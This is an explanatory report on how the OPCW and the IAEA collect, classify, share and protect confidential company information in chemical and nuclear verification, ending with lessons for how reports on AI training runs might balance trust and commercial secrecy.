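# How the OPCW and the IAEA protect company secrets, and what reports on AI training runs would need

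## What chemical and nuclear inspectors are told, and why companies care

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that states keep their promises not to make chemical weapons or turn civilian nuclear material into bombs. Much of what they check belongs to companies. Both bodies work from declarations, which are reports that governments must send under a treaty and often compile from company data. Their inspectors also visit working plants, where they can see more than the declarations contain.

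The OPCW carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention, which entered into force in 1997 and now has 193 member states. The United States destroyed the last declared stockpile in 2023, and most inspections now take place in ordinary industry. In 2024, 200 of 229 inspections were industrial (OPCW, 2025). Eighty countries had by then declared 5,502 industrial facilities. The Convention covers these facilities because many chemicals are used in both weapons and civilian products. Thiodiglycol is an ingredient of mustard gas and also of inks and dyes. Phosgene killed soldiers in the First World War and is now a raw material for plastics.

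The IAEA, founded in 1957, uses accounting, monitoring and inspection to check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. According to the IAEA, these safeguards cover 190 states and more than 1,300 facilities and other locations. Most of these states have promised under the Non-Proliferation Treaty to put all their nuclear material under safeguards. In *The Protection of Confidential Information Under the Projected Chemical Weapons Convention*, a paper for the Istituto Affari Internazionali, Greco (1991) pointed out that nuclear inspectors keep account of uranium, plutonium and thorium, which are easy to detect because they are radioactive. Chemical inspectors have to look for a very large number of substances, so they are more likely to come across business that has nothing to do with weapons.

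### From the plant to The Hague or Vienna

A chemical company reports to its own government, where an office called the National Authority deals with the OPCW. The explanatory text to India's implementing law, published by the legal database Indian Kanoon, lists the office's tasks as collecting the data, checking them for consistency, filing the declarations, negotiating the terms of inspections and protecting confidential information. Tanzman and Kellman (2000), in *Collecting Information at the National Level for Declaration*, found that Japan, South Korea and New Zealand had another agency gather the company data, partly because a National Authority may have little experience of dealing with private firms. Most of the countries they surveyed punished failure to report with fines or prison. In Canada, the maximum prison sentence in 2000 was five years.

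Thiodiglycol, for example, is on Schedule 2, the middle one of the Convention's three lists of chemicals. An American company whose plant makes more than a tonne of it a year files forms twice a year with the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Department of Commerce. Forms on the previous year are due by 28 February, and forms on plans for the next year by 3 September. BIS forwards the plant's data to the OPCW, which gives some of the data to other member governments that ask.

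The treaty fixes what goes into such a declaration. Under the *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, as published on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, the government must give:

- the owner, the address and the building that houses the plant;
- the plant's main activities, and whether it makes only the listed chemical or other products too;
- its production capacity for each listed chemical;
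- the total amounts that the site produced, processed, consumed, imported and exported;
- the amounts it expects to produce, process or consume next year, and when;
- the purposes of the chemical, including the countries that receive direct exports.

BIS's *Chemical Weapons Convention Declaration and Report Handbook* (2025) shows how detailed the declarations can be. Companies report most Schedule 2 quantities to the nearest ten kilograms, and exports to each country to the nearest tenth of a tonne. The form has room for six separate periods of planned production, each with a starting and an ending month. But companies don't name their domestic buyers, and only tick a box for "other industry", "trader" or "other destination".

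Schedule 3 covers chemicals with large commercial markets, such as phosgene, and the treaty requires less detail about them. Under the *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, in the copy from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), the government reports a plant's output as one of five ranges. The lowest is 30 to 200 tonnes and the highest starts at 100,000. The government does not declare the plant's capacity. Most of the facilities, 4,617 of the 5,502, make organic chemicals that are on none of the schedules. The form for these plants, *Declaration of "Other Chemical Production Facilities"* (2013), has spaces for the site's name, owner, address and coordinates and for codes describing its main activities, with a column beside them for confidentiality marks.

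The IAEA, too, gets most of its information from states rather than directly from operators, in accounting reports, advance notices of transfers and descriptions of each facility's design. For a plant that makes reactor fuel, these cover how much uranium arrived, how much is on hand, how much left, and how the building and its equipment are arranged. Inspectors then compare the plant's own books with the state's reports, count and weigh items, take measurements with radiation detectors, and walk through the plant to check the design description. They may also wipe surfaces for dust, since traces of material can reveal undeclared work. Because these samples pick up whatever is there, they can also reveal things an honest operator never meant to report.

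In the chemical system, a company owes its government accurate reports, and the government owes the OPCW accurate declarations. In many countries the government also owes the company secrecy. Tanzman and Kellman cite a British law under which anyone who wrongly disclosed such information risked two years in prison. The OPCW, however, owes its duty of confidentiality to states rather than companies. Under the treaty's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* (the Confidentiality Annex), information is confidential if the state that supplied it designates it so, or if the Director-General judges that disclosure could damage that state or the working of the Convention. Governments that receive the information must protect it according to its level of confidentiality. OPCW staff sign individual secrecy agreements that last until five years after their employment ends.

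Neither test mentions companies. Greco noticed this while the treaty was still a draft, and thought it might be better for governments to take companies' suggestions into account than to add companies to the text. The later, more detailed OPCW Policy on Confidentiality (2017) partly takes companies into account by requiring the Director-General to weigh possible damage to "a commercial firm". But a firm that wants its data marked as sensitive still has to go through its government. Similarly, the IAEA's Statute forbids staff to disclose industrial secrets, but its safeguards agreements are with states.

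### What a competitor could use

Confidential business information is company data, such as process details, costs or customers, whose disclosure would help a competitor. Tanzman and Kellman define it as information that gives its holder a commercial advantage because competitors and the public do not widely know it. The US regulation, BIS's *Confidential Business Information*, instead lists a dozen categories, among them pricing data, research data, any plant design or operating method and "any chemical structure", and adds other trade secrets at the end. The list is easier to apply than the definition but broader in places, since it covers even chemical structures published in textbooks.

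BIS has marked the fields on its forms that fall under the law. For a Schedule 2 plant, confidential business information includes the capacity figures and everything on the forms for individual chemicals, such as amounts, exports and planned production, but not the owner or address. For plants that make only unlisted chemicals, no field counts, although a company can still argue in a cover letter that a particular entry should. If other governments classified the fields the same way, more than four-fifths of the world's declared facilities would reveal no business secrets in their declarations. The United States nevertheless asks the OPCW to treat all US facility data as "protected", the middle of the organisation's three sensitivity levels.

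Capacity alone is of little use to a rival, but combined with last year's output it shows how much slack a plant has, and therefore whether its owner could take on a big new order or survive a price war. The planned months of production show when the plant will stand idle. Exports by country can nearly identify a customer if only one firm in the country buys the chemical. All of this information is useful to a rival, but it is out of date in a year or two.

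Process conditions and equipment design keep their value much longer. Tanzman and Kellman stress that chemical companies compete on small refinements, and a firm in a niche market may depend on a few trade secrets. A rival that learned the temperature, the catalyst or the order of the steps could copy years of research, and the firm could not undo the disclosure. Very little of this information is in the declarations, but inspectors can come across it on site. The OPCW policy's examples for its strictest category are largely things inspectors would see there, and they include process flow diagrams, data on technological processes and their parameters, and a detailed list of customers with the quantities sold to each. Companies therefore worry most about inspections, because the declarations sent to The Hague contain less valuable secrets.

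Military secrets are in the same category, and the policy mentions national security and commercial secrecy together, but governments have different reasons for protecting each. A government guards the layout of an army depot to protect itself against an adversary. When it guards a reactor recipe, it is protecting a company's property, and the firm that would profit from a leak may well be in an allied country. In the nuclear industry, one item can be both kinds of secret. An enrichment centrifuge design is worth money to the company that owns it and would also help a state that wanted bomb material.

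A state can use the same confidentiality label for its own embarrassing history as for a company's process data. Eight states have declared chemical weapons to the OPCW, and the OPCW report names seven of them. It calls the eighth "a State Party" because that state asked the OPCW to treat its name as highly protected. All the declared stockpiles are gone, so the request is very unlikely to protect an arsenal, and it has no obvious commercial purpose. The report doesn't explain the request, but political embarrassment is the most likely reason. However, the policy forbids states from using confidentiality to conceal a breach of the treaty.

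### How the chemical industry came to back the treaty

States negotiated the Convention at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva. According to Greco, the use of chemical weapons in the Iran–Iraq war and better relations between Washington and Moscow gave the talks new momentum. The big Western industry associations then supported the treaty in principle, insisted on protection for their data, and began to meet the negotiators regularly. At a conference of governments and industry in Canberra in September 1989, many associations repeated their support and offered to start monitoring themselves before the treaty was ready. In June 1991 they gave the delegations joint proposals for verifying that factories were not making chemical weapons.

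France proposed a separate annex on confidentiality in 1989. Industry's demands were more practical, and it got some of them. One was for facility agreements, written arrangements for inspecting a particular site, which could settle in advance what inspectors would see there. Companies liked them because they took account of each plant's peculiarities, but Sweden wanted to drop them as too expensive. As a compromise, the finished treaty gives a Schedule 2 site a facility agreement unless the government and the OPCW both think it unnecessary, while a Schedule 3 site gets one only if its government asks.

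The European industry federation, CEFIC, had less success on a proposed extra system of short-notice inspections. It wanted them to cover only the most dangerous chemicals, listed on Schedule 1, in part to protect confidential information. Most Western governments thought the inspections would be ineffective unless they also covered Schedules 2 and 3. Greco thought choosing sites at random would ease companies' worries, because an inspection would then not imply an accusation. The treaty uses random selection for Schedule 3 plants, weighted by geography and by what the OPCW knows about each site.

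Industry's support was therefore conditional from the start. Governments had reason to care about the conditions because they needed companies to keep the records and fill in the forms, and needed domestic support for joining the treaty.

### Enough to trust, too much to tell

A government gives up its chemical weapons on the understanding that others have done the same, and it wants evidence that they have. The OPCW policy states explicitly that states accept intrusive checks and that, in return, the organisation seeks only the information it needs and protects what it gets. The policy also maintains that disclosure and secrecy are "not necessarily in conflict". That is fair where approximate figures are enough, as with the five bands for Schedule 3. It is harder to accept for Schedule 2, where inspectors need the actual tonnage to confirm that production matches the declared level and that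 nobody has diverted the product.

The treaty gives different readers different amounts of information. Other governments can request a list of Schedule 2 sites with their owners, addresses, main activities and chemicals. The list leaves out capacities, tonnages, planned dates and purposes, so a government that doubts another country's figures has to rely on the OPCW's inspectors. Even this shorter list contains information that companies regard as their own. BIS treats every field on its Schedule 2 chemical form as confidential business information, including the chemical's name. Any of the other 192 members can request that name, and some of them own chemical companies.

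Greco warned that overly strict secrecy could hamper the openness that confidence in a treaty depends on. He reported that calls for the IAEA to publish more about its work were growing by 1991.

Reports on AI training runs, the weeks-long or months-long computations that produce AI models, would raise the same conflict. Other governments would need to know enough about a run to trust that its developer was following agreed rules, but a competitor could learn from the same facts how much computing power the developer has and what it is planning.

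## How the OPCW classifies and shares declarations

Most of a company's secrets never reach the OPCW, because the treaty doesn't require their disclosure. Part A of the OPCW's Confidentiality Annex, the general rules on handling information, lets the organisation require only "the minimum amount of information and data" that it needs for its work. The organisation must also specify what it wants as precisely as possible. An official can't require a plant's catalyst to be declared, for example, unless the OPCW needs to know it for its work.

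A government can designate the information it sends as confidential without giving reasons. The Director-General, who heads the OPCW's staff (the Technical Secretariat), can also judge information confidential, but must weigh four factors under the OPCW policy. Two favour secrecy: the damage that disclosure could do to a state, a company, a person or the Convention, and the advantage it could give to someone else, such as a rival firm. The other two, the need for effective verification and the benefit of telling the world how the treaty is working, favour openness. Governments "could also consider" these factors when they designate their own information, but they are not required to.

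Confidential information must have a classification category, and the government that supplied it chooses the category. If a government sends something that looks confidential but has no mark, the Director-General or a delegate applies a provisional category and promptly asks the government to confirm, change or remove it. For documents that the secretariat writes, the author proposes a category and the Director-General makes the final decision. Many of these documents use information from governments, and each such document must be classified at least as highly as its most sensitive source.

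### Restricted, Protected and Highly Protected

The three categories differ in how much harm a leak would do. The test for each category covers harm to the Convention, states, companies and individuals.

| Category | Harm from a leak | Examples in the policy |
|---|---|---|
| OPCW Restricted | Would be "prejudicial" | General reports on the results of verification; routine confidential letters between governments and the secretariat |
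| OPCW Protected | May cause "substantial damage" | Unpublished information about production processes; general information about sales and cost factors; inspection reports |
| OPCW Highly Protected | Would cause "serious damage" | Process flow diagrams; site plans and photographs; specific process parameters; a detailed customer list with the quantities sold to each |

Whether business information is Protected or Highly Protected depends mostly on how detailed it is. A rough breakdown of a plant's costs would be Protected, while the names of its customers and how many tonnes each bought would be Highly Protected. The policy's examples of Restricted information include no trade secrets of this kind.

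The examples for all three categories include declarations, but only if the state that submits them considers them that sensitive. So the examples don't help a government decide how to mark a declaration, and two governments can mark declarations about identical plants differently.

In a supplement to its declarations handbook, the OPCW (2008) told governments that its staff strictly control even unclassified submissions and don't make them public without the consent of the state that sent them.

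A government can set an end date for a classification when it sends the information. If it doesn't, the classification lasts indefinitely. The Confidentiality Annex had called for criteria to ensure the "justified durability" of secrecy, which seems to mean that information should stay secret only as long as there is a reason for it. The unlimited default requires no such reason, so a plant's production schedule for one spring keeps its category until someone changes it, even though the schedule is of no use to a rival ten years later.

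The secretariat can lower the classification of information from a government only with that government's written consent. Senior secretariat staff, or another government that has received the information, may ask for a change if they have a clear operational need. The secretariat also needs consent to downgrade information it has copied into its own documents, such as a production figure from a declaration. If the originating government asks for a change, the secretariat makes it, although the Director-General may first discuss the consequences with that government.

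### From room B.12 to encrypted files

For the OPCW's first 17 years, classified documents were delivered by hand. This was still the only authorised method when the secretariat launched an electronic system, according to the OPCW's *Secure Information Exchange (SIX)* (2014). Under the procedure in the 2008 supplement, an accredited representative of the member state made an appointment, went to room B.12 at headquarters and showed an OPCW identity card to two members of staff, who took the document and signed a consignment note. The secretariat asked governments not to use email, post, courier or ordinary fax.

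Documents going the other way followed the same route. The secretariat sent a fax saying that "a document" was ready for collection, and left out the title if that was also confidential. At official meetings, each member state got one copy of each confidential paper, and the staff were not allowed to make extra copies for it.

Many documents also had to travel between The Hague and national capitals by diplomatic pouch, so secrecy could slow verification. In its *Update on the Secure Information Exchange System* (2017), the OPCW secretariat warned that the pouch could delay declarations, and with them the evaluation of the data and the planning of inspections.

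The electronic system, SIX, uses pairs of cryptographic keys. Anyone can encrypt a file with the recipient's public key, but only the matching private key can decrypt it. Under the terms in the OPCW's *Update on the Secure Information Exchange System* (2025), a government may name up to four users, each with a key pair. The sender encrypts and signs the file, then uploads it. SIX emails the recipient when the file is waiting and the sender when the recipient has downloaded it. These emails are not encrypted, so they must not contain anything classified. SIX logs every action, and the secretariat can use the logs in an investigation.

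The terms also specify who must protect a file at each stage of a transfer. When a government sends a file, the secretariat becomes responsible for it once the upload succeeds. When the secretariat sends a file, it stays responsible until the receiving government first downloads the file, and then that government must protect it.

The 2025 terms now let the secretariat use SIX to send files of any category, up to Highly Protected, including files with information about states that have not registered for the system. The secretariat sends letters about trade discrepancies when one country's declared exports don't match another's declared imports. In 2017, it could send these letters electronically only if both countries had registered. A government could therefore keep this information off the system by not registering, which is no longer possible.

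According to the OPCW's *Update on the Secure Information Exchange System* (2026), 69 states and 137 users had registered for the system (SIX) by April 2026, up from 44 states and 73 users in July 2017. Of the 72 declarations on 2025 activities received by April 2026, 42 came through SIX and the rest through older methods, which the OPCW still allows.

### Who can open the file in The Hague

The secretariat stores confidential information on its own premises, although some of it may stay with a National Authority or under lock at the plant. As far as effective verification allows, it uses codes so that the stored information doesn't directly identify the plant. Someone who found a single file would then see production figures without knowing whose they were.

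Under the OPCW policy, staff may see confidential information only if they need it for their work, whatever their rank. Each job description specifies what confidential information the post requires. A branch head who has no task involving a particular plant therefore has no right to see its file. The Director-General settles doubtful cases. Outside experts and laboratories need specific authorisation and a secrecy agreement, and the secretariat tells the government concerned.

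The secretariat also records who has had access to confidential information, with the date and time. For Highly Protected information, it documents each person's access case by case and keeps track of who has the material. Copying it normally requires a senior colleague's recorded consent, and every copy is numbered. If a figure leaks, these records shorten the list of suspects, though they can't stop someone from memorising it.

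The secretariat must give a government at least 30 days' notice of which staff members will get access to confidential information about activities on its territory. Inside the OPCW, the Office of Confidentiality and Security supervises the daily procedures, and a separate oversight office audits them. The Director-General reports to the member states every year on how the system is working, including the number of confidential items and clearances and any reported losses.

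### Stricter handling, same readers

A declaration's category determines how carefully people must store, copy and send it. Who may read it depends on its subject and on what the reader needs it for, so a Highly Protected declaration does not necessarily go to fewer governments than a Restricted one.

Paragraph 2(b) of the OPCW's Confidentiality Annex requires the OPCW to routinely give other governments the data they need to be assured that everyone is complying, including the initial and annual declarations. The policy describes these governments as having an "unconditional" need to know. It repeats the instruction to share such information under each of the three categories, and staff don't have to seek approval each time. A government that marks its declarations Highly Protected therefore gets stricter handling for them, but it can't use the mark to keep other member states from receiving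 what the treaty entitles them to.

However, the declarations that the secretariat distributes to other governments twice a year are redacted. It informally calls each set a "batch". In 2025 it sent them through SIX to 35 states, fewer than one in five members. That count excludes any sets that governments received by the older methods.

The terms for SIX don't specify what the secretariat redacts. The most likely guide is the list of Schedule 2 sites that other governments can request, which leaves out capacities and tonnages. Paragraph 2(b) refers to declarations "in accordance with" the part of the treaty that provides for this list, so that paragraph probably allows redaction. "Routinely" also seems to mean only that the OPCW sends this information when governments request it. Under the policy, staff copy and send the information in accordance with governments' requests, and BIS's *Part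 718*, the American regulation on confidential business information, says that the OPCW may disclose it to other states "if requested".

The main risk to a company comes after a government receives the batch, because that government may pass the information on to its own agencies and to other authorised bodies and individuals concerned with the treaty. It must protect the information at least as well as comparable secrets of its own. If the OPCW asks, it must also explain how it handles the information and name the people who have received it. The report of the OPCW's First Review Conference, a meeting of the member states in 2003, noted that only 44 states had provided details of their handling. The others may still have been careful, but companies were relying on them without that explanation.

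All of this sharing is dissemination, because the information stays within the OPCW and its member governments. Passing it to anyone else is release, which has much stricter rules. Release covers publication as well as disclosure to a government outside the treaty or to another international body such as the United Nations.

The Director-General can publish three kinds of information without asking the member states to vote:

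- general information about the treaty's implementation that doesn't relate to any particular state;
- facts about the OPCW itself, except on security and personnel;
- unclassified information about a state that has asked for or agreed to its publication.

The OPCW can release confidential information about a state outside the organisation if that state agrees. Otherwise the Executive Council or the full conference of member states has to decide, and the policy still requires the Director-General to obtain the state's written consent. A state may not withhold consent to escape its obligations under the treaty, but the policy provides no quick way to overrule one that does. An approved release can still have conditions, such as letting the recipient see a document only on a screen during a meeting or requiring its return after a fixed time.

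### One plant, three documents

Suppose a fictional company, Calder Inks, makes 400 tonnes of thiodiglycol a year at a plant in Ohio. The company has an annual declaration, a process diagram and a customer list.

| Document | Category | Where it is | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual declaration | Protected | BIS in Washington and the OPCW in The Hague | OPCW staff whose tasks require it; other member governments, in redacted form |
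| Process diagram | Handled as Highly Protected | Locked at the plant | Inspectors, during an inspection that requires it |
| Customer list | Handled as Highly Protected | Locked at the plant | Inspectors, if they need it to check the declaration |

The declaration is classified as Protected because the United States requests that category for all the facility information it declares. It contains the plant's capacity, the 400 tonnes and the countries that buy direct exports. A declarations analyst in The Hague can read this information, and so can inspectors preparing a visit. If the redacted version follows the treaty's list for Schedule 2, a government in Europe would learn that Calder Inks owns a plant at this address that makes thiodiglycol, but not how much it makes.

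In the United States, the BIS regulation also requires the government to give confidential business information in a declaration to a congressional committee with jurisdiction if its chair or senior minority member asks in writing, and to other federal agencies that need it to enforce the law. Members of the public can file a freedom-of-information request, but the government will release the company's confidential figures only if it decides that disclosure is in the national interest.

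The declaration includes neither the diagram nor the customer list. OPCW policy allows such material to stay at the plant, where inspectors can use it. While it stays there, the secretariat does not classify it, but inspectors must treat it as if it were Highly Protected. If the United States let inspectors take a copy of the diagram to The Hague, the copy would normally be Highly Protected, and each reader there would need written permission to see it.

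So the OPCW's files normally don't contain the two documents that a rival would pay most for. This protects Calder Inks better than any classification category could, because someone who steals files from the OPCW in The Hague won't get a diagram that is kept in Ohio. The arrangement works only because inspectors can go to Ohio and see the diagram.

### Signs of over-classification

Delegates at the 2003 conference heard that governments had classified 85% of the information they had submitted. The delegates encouraged governments to review their habits and, if possible, choose lower categories to make the work more efficient. They represented the governments that had chosen the categories, so their request suggests that they probably thought the levels were too high. The 85% figure alone doesn't show this, because it combines all three categories and companies have good reason to want their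 capacities and exports kept confidential.

More recent figures, which cover only SIX, support the same conclusion. Of the 2,588 documents that governments had sent through the system from 2014 to April 2026, 13.8% were unclassified, down from 14.8% of 2,338 documents a year earlier. This implies that only about 11 of the 250 documents added that year were unclassified. Governments have less reason to use a secure system for unclassified files, so the unclassified share of the OPCW's records as a whole may be higher.

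The United States marks even the forms for plants making only unlisted chemicals as Protected, the level for information whose leak might cause substantial damage. Yet the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) counts none of the fields on these forms as confidential business information, and many of the plant addresses on them are probably on company websites.

The American policy has advantages for security and convenience. The 2003 conference noted fears that terrorists might attack chemical plants, and a complete national list would be more useful to an attacker than a single address. A uniform rule also saves officials from having to judge every form. But these advantages have little to do with how sensitive each item is, which the OPCW's policy expects governments to consider when they choose a category.

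Governments have an incentive to choose high categories. If they mark a document too low, they may harm one of their own companies, while most of the extra work from marking it too high falls to the secretariat and other governments. Under the policy, the Director-General cannot lower a category against the supplier's wishes. Several of the OPCW's own rules also lead to higher categories. A document must carry the category of its most sensitive part, although the author may mark less sensitive paragraphs separately. When two countries want different categories for a letter about a trade discrepancy, the secretariat applies the higher one.

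Over-classification hinders verification mainly by slowing it down, because staff have to record, number, lock away and hand over material that may not need such handling. It doesn't hide declarations from other member states, because a declaration's category doesn't limit which governments receive it. SIX has removed much of the delay for governments that use it.

In 2003 the conference found that the rules didn't provide for destroying confidential documents or lowering their categories over the long term. The current policy requires procedures for destroying documents securely and lets the Director-General ask governments from time to time to agree to declassify theirs. If a government doesn't answer, its documents keep their category.

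Confidentiality leaves the public with less information than governments have. The secretariat sends governments its annual Verification Implementation Report, but the report is classified, so outsiders have to rely on published totals, such as the number of inspections. A researcher could not tell from these totals whether the OPCW was inspecting the right plants, or whether one country's declarations had changed suspiciously.

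Over-classification is only partly to blame for this. Even if every government marked its declarations unclassified, the release rules would still bar publication until each government agreed. Lower classifications would make the secretariat's work easier but would do little for public accountability on their own. The Confidentiality Annex allows the OPCW to release any information with the express consent of the state it concerns, so a government that wants more openness can start with its own declarations.

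## How the IAEA protects safeguards data

Nuclear safeguards agreements forbid the IAEA from passing what it learns about one state to any other, with a narrow exception for its Board of Governors, the group of member states that supervises safeguards. The OPCW, by contrast, has to share declarations with its member governments.

### Four layers of rules

Article VII.F of the IAEA's Statute, in force since 1957, forbids the Director General and the staff to disclose "any industrial secret or other confidential information" that they learn through their official duties. It binds these individuals rather than the organisation, and does not specify how documents should be stored or who may read them. *Communication dated 4 February 2021 from the Permanent Mission* (2021), a letter from Iran that the agency circulated, quotes the staff regulations, which forbid staff to give unpublished information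 to any person or government without authorisation, or to use it for private gain. These restrictions continue after staff leave, without the OPCW's five-year limit.

The safeguards rules of 1965, known as INFCIRC/66, extended the duty to the agency itself. Paragraph 13, as reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), requires the IAEA to take "every precaution to protect commercial and industrial secrets". Paragraph 14 bars it from publishing safeguards information or giving it to any state, organisation or person, with a few exceptions. The Board and the staff who need specific information about a country may have it, but only as far as the agency's work requires. The Board may also publish summarised lists of safeguarded items on its own authority, and more if all the states directly concerned agree. These paragraphs bind the agency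 only where a safeguards agreement includes them, and agreements of this type cover particular plants or materials rather than a whole country.

INFCIRC/153, the 1972 model for comprehensive agreements, covers all the nuclear material in a country's peaceful activities, so it brought entire industries under the secrecy rules. Paragraph 5 keeps the ban on sharing and makes publication harder. It drops the clause that allowed fuller publication, and the Board can now decide to publish even a summary of a country's nuclear material only if the states directly concerned agree.

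Paragraph 8 lets the agency ask for only "the minimum amount of information and data" it needs, a phrase the drafters of the chemical treaty later used too. It also lets a state avoid sending its most sensitive design information to Vienna, as long as inspectors can read it on the state's premises and return to reread it.

The fourth layer, the model Additional Protocol of 1997, came with a large increase in what states had to declare. According to the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022), these declarations cover fuel-cycle research, the buildings on nuclear sites, nuclear-related manufacturing and exports of specified equipment. Some of the companies this information concerns never handle uranium. In return, Article 15 requires the IAEA to maintain "a stringent regime" to protect commercial, technological and industrial secrets. The regime must include principles for handling information,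 conditions of staff employment and procedures for breaches. The Board must approve it and review it periodically.

By June 2025, 144 states had an Additional Protocol in force and 47 others had only a safeguards agreement. The IAEA's confidentiality regime applies to both groups because it covers all the confidential information the agency acquires.

### How an American company keeps a drawing out of Vienna

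Paragraph 8 leaves the choice about sensitive designs to the state, so a company has to persuade its own government. A US company applies to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian nuclear plants, under 10 CFR 75.13, *Communication of information to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA)*. The NRC normally sends the IAEA everything companies submit under the NRC's safeguards reporting rules.

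Suppose a company that makes reactor fuel has to submit a description of its plant, and one drawing shows a furnace that its rivals don't have. When the company submits the drawing, it must point it out and fully explain its reasons for doing so. The drawing must also be something the company customarily keeps confidential.

The NRC then weighs the company's competitive position against the American promise to cooperate with the IAEA. It also considers the IAEA's own duty to protect secrets, which probably weakens the company's case, since there is less reason to keep a drawing in America if it would be safe in Vienna. If the NRC agrees to the request, it chooses a place where the drawing will remain "readily available" and tells the company where that is. This lets IAEA inspectors study the furnace without the agency keeping a copy of the drawing that could be stolen.

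Asking the NRC to withhold a document from the American public doesn't count as asking it not to send the document to the IAEA in Vienna. A company that wants both has to refer specifically to section 75.13, which sets no deadline for the NRC's decision.

The NRC can also decide that the IAEA will neither receive nor see certain information, where the safeguards agreements allow it. Most countries could not do this, because paragraph 8 requires them to let inspectors see the information they keep in the country. The United States has more freedom because it is a nuclear-weapon state and accepts safeguards voluntarily. A companion rule, 10 CFR 95.36, covers classified national security information. IAEA representatives need written authorisation from the NRC to see such material at a company, and the company must keep a record for five years of each document it releases to them.

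An American nuclear company has to argue for each document, but if it succeeds, the document stays in the United States. American chemical companies' data go to the OPCW in The Hague, although they are automatically marked Protected.

### Designs from reactor vendors

The IAEA increasingly wants to see plant designs before construction starts. It calls this "safeguards by design", and it aims to plan for cameras, seals and measurements while changes to the layout are still cheap. In *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025), the IAEA reported that it was preparing for molten salt reactors, floating reactors, pebble bed reactors and microreactors. Member states support much of this work through voluntary programmes.

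The process is voluntary and doesn't replace a state's duty to provide design information early. A vendor may therefore discuss a reactor with the agency before any government has to declare it. Paragraph 5 protects information that the IAEA obtains in connection with implementing a safeguards agreement, which might not include an early conversation with a vendor. Article VII.F and the 1997 regime are broader and would still apply. The IAEA's account of this work mentions no separate confidentiality terms for vendors, who would have to rely on the general rules unless they negotiated better terms.

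### Inside the safeguards department

The detailed rules are in two unpublished IAEA Board papers from 1997, GOV/2897 and GOV/2959. The Board endorsed the first in March and asked for a supplement, which a group of experts discussed in November. According to Iran's letter, a state may ask the agency to classify a document as "safeguards confidential", and the agency may never declassify it without that state's consent. The OPCW also needs the state's consent to declassify a document.

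The IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014), a restricted Board paper that a law blog has posted, gives more detail. The safeguards department had its own computer network, separate from the rest of the agency. Staff kept classified papers in safes inside secure offices, and the department controlled access to every floor it occupied. It encrypted laptops and USB sticks and logged all activity on its systems. All agency employees signed a confidentiality undertaking before seeing any of the agency's information, and another when they left. Internal and external auditors checked the arrangements.

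The department has since reinforced some of these defences. The IAEA said in its 2025 report that it keeps information at the higher classification levels on systems with no internet connection. It had also improved its detection of attacks on its internet-connected network in response to more frequent intrusion attempts, and expected to finish replacing its door controls, alarms and video monitoring in early 2026. The department has also introduced a chatbot for administrative work, and runs the language model offline so that no data leave the building.

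None of these accounts defines the classification levels, gives examples of what belongs in each or reports how many documents they contain. A chemical company can look up the OPCW's categories and examples, but a nuclear company can't look up the IAEA's. The IAEA has good reason to be vague about its alarms and its network, but its category definitions would be of little use to a hacker and would help a company decide which documents to try to keep on its own premises.

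Governments can use the State Declarations Portal, a secure website that the IAEA launched in 2017, to send accounting reports, declarations under the Additional Protocol and descriptions of plant designs. The IAEA replies through the same site. By June 2025, 127 states had joined, along with the European Commission and the joint Brazilian–Argentine nuclear inspectorate. About half as many states have registered for SIX, the OPCW's system.

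Some plants report much more often, through what the IAEA calls mailbox declarations. The operator sends data to a secure electronic mailbox in nearly real time, so that inspectors can arrive at short notice and check them. A fuel plant might report its receipts, material in process, products and shipments every day. A competitor who obtained a year of these messages could work out how fast the plant runs, when it stops and how regularly it delivers, none of which would be clear from annual totals.

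### From the evaluation group to the public

| Reader | What they normally receive |
|---|---|
| Safeguards staff | The declarations and inspection findings that their duties require |
| The inspected state | The results and conclusions of inspections on its territory |
| The Board of Governors | A yearly report on safeguards everywhere, and special reports on a few countries |
| Other member states | Board reports, through a restricted website |
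| UN Security Council | Reports on Iran |
| The public | A yearly statement of conclusions with a summary, and whatever else the Board releases |

The IAEA has a state evaluation group, led by a country officer, for every state with a safeguards agreement. The group compares the state's declarations with inspection results, satellite images, trade data and any other information the agency has. Its members know more about the state than anyone else in the agency, and may therefore see a company's figures alongside much other information about the same company.

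The agency usually tells the inspected state what it found within 60 days. It also tells governments when reports of a nuclear material transfer don't match, which is one of the few ways one country's data reach another. If a country reports sending uranium abroad and the buyer's government reports no delivery, the agency lists the shipment in a quarterly message to the buyer's government. It ignores very small amounts, up to about 16 grams for plutonium.

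The Board has 35 members and generally meets five times a year, according to NTI's *International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) Board of Governors* (2024). Its papers go to far more than 35 governments, because the agency distributes them on a website called GovAtom. Iran said GovAtom had more than 1,000 users from all the member states, including people who no longer worked at their countries' missions. In 2014 the site was on the agency's general network, outside the protected safeguards network. So a detail about a plant loses much of its protection once the Director General includes it in a report to the Board.

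Reports on Iran circulate even more widely. In November 2025 a Board resolution, published by the IAEA (2025), noted that the requests for reporting under six earlier Security Council resolutions had been back in force since 28 September. The Director General's next report under the new resolution, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026), went to the Board and the Security Council in parallel. It was dated 27 February and marked "For official use only", but anyone can now read it on the website Iran Watch.

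Most countries are never the subject of such a report. For them, the main document is the annual Safeguards Implementation Report, which goes to the Board. In June 2025 the Board allowed the agency to publish the conclusions for 2024 and a summary, but not the whole report. A law blog has posted the full report for 2019 (IAEA, 2020), where the section on "areas of difficulty in safeguards implementation" takes up about a page.

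### What other governments can't check

The IAEA protects company secrets better than the OPCW does because fewer people have copies of a declaration. A government with its own nuclear company also can't ask the IAEA for a list of the plants that the company's rivals run and what those plants do.

Because the IAEA keeps countries' declarations confidential, other governments can't check them. If a satellite photograph shows a new building beside a fuel plant, for example, another government can't look for the building in the country's declaration. It can only send the photograph to the IAEA, whose staff can make the comparison. Governments send the agency information about each other, including intelligence and records of exports they have refused. In 2014 the IAEA said this was a very small part of the information it uses, and that some of it had turned out not to be credible. Governments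 might send better information if they knew what the other country had already declared.

Member governments also have to trust the inspectors. At the OPCW, a government can at least compare another country's list of declared plants with what it knows about that country's industry. An IAEA member receives the agency's conclusion that a country's nuclear material is in peaceful use, but needs some other way to judge how thorough the inspectors' work was.

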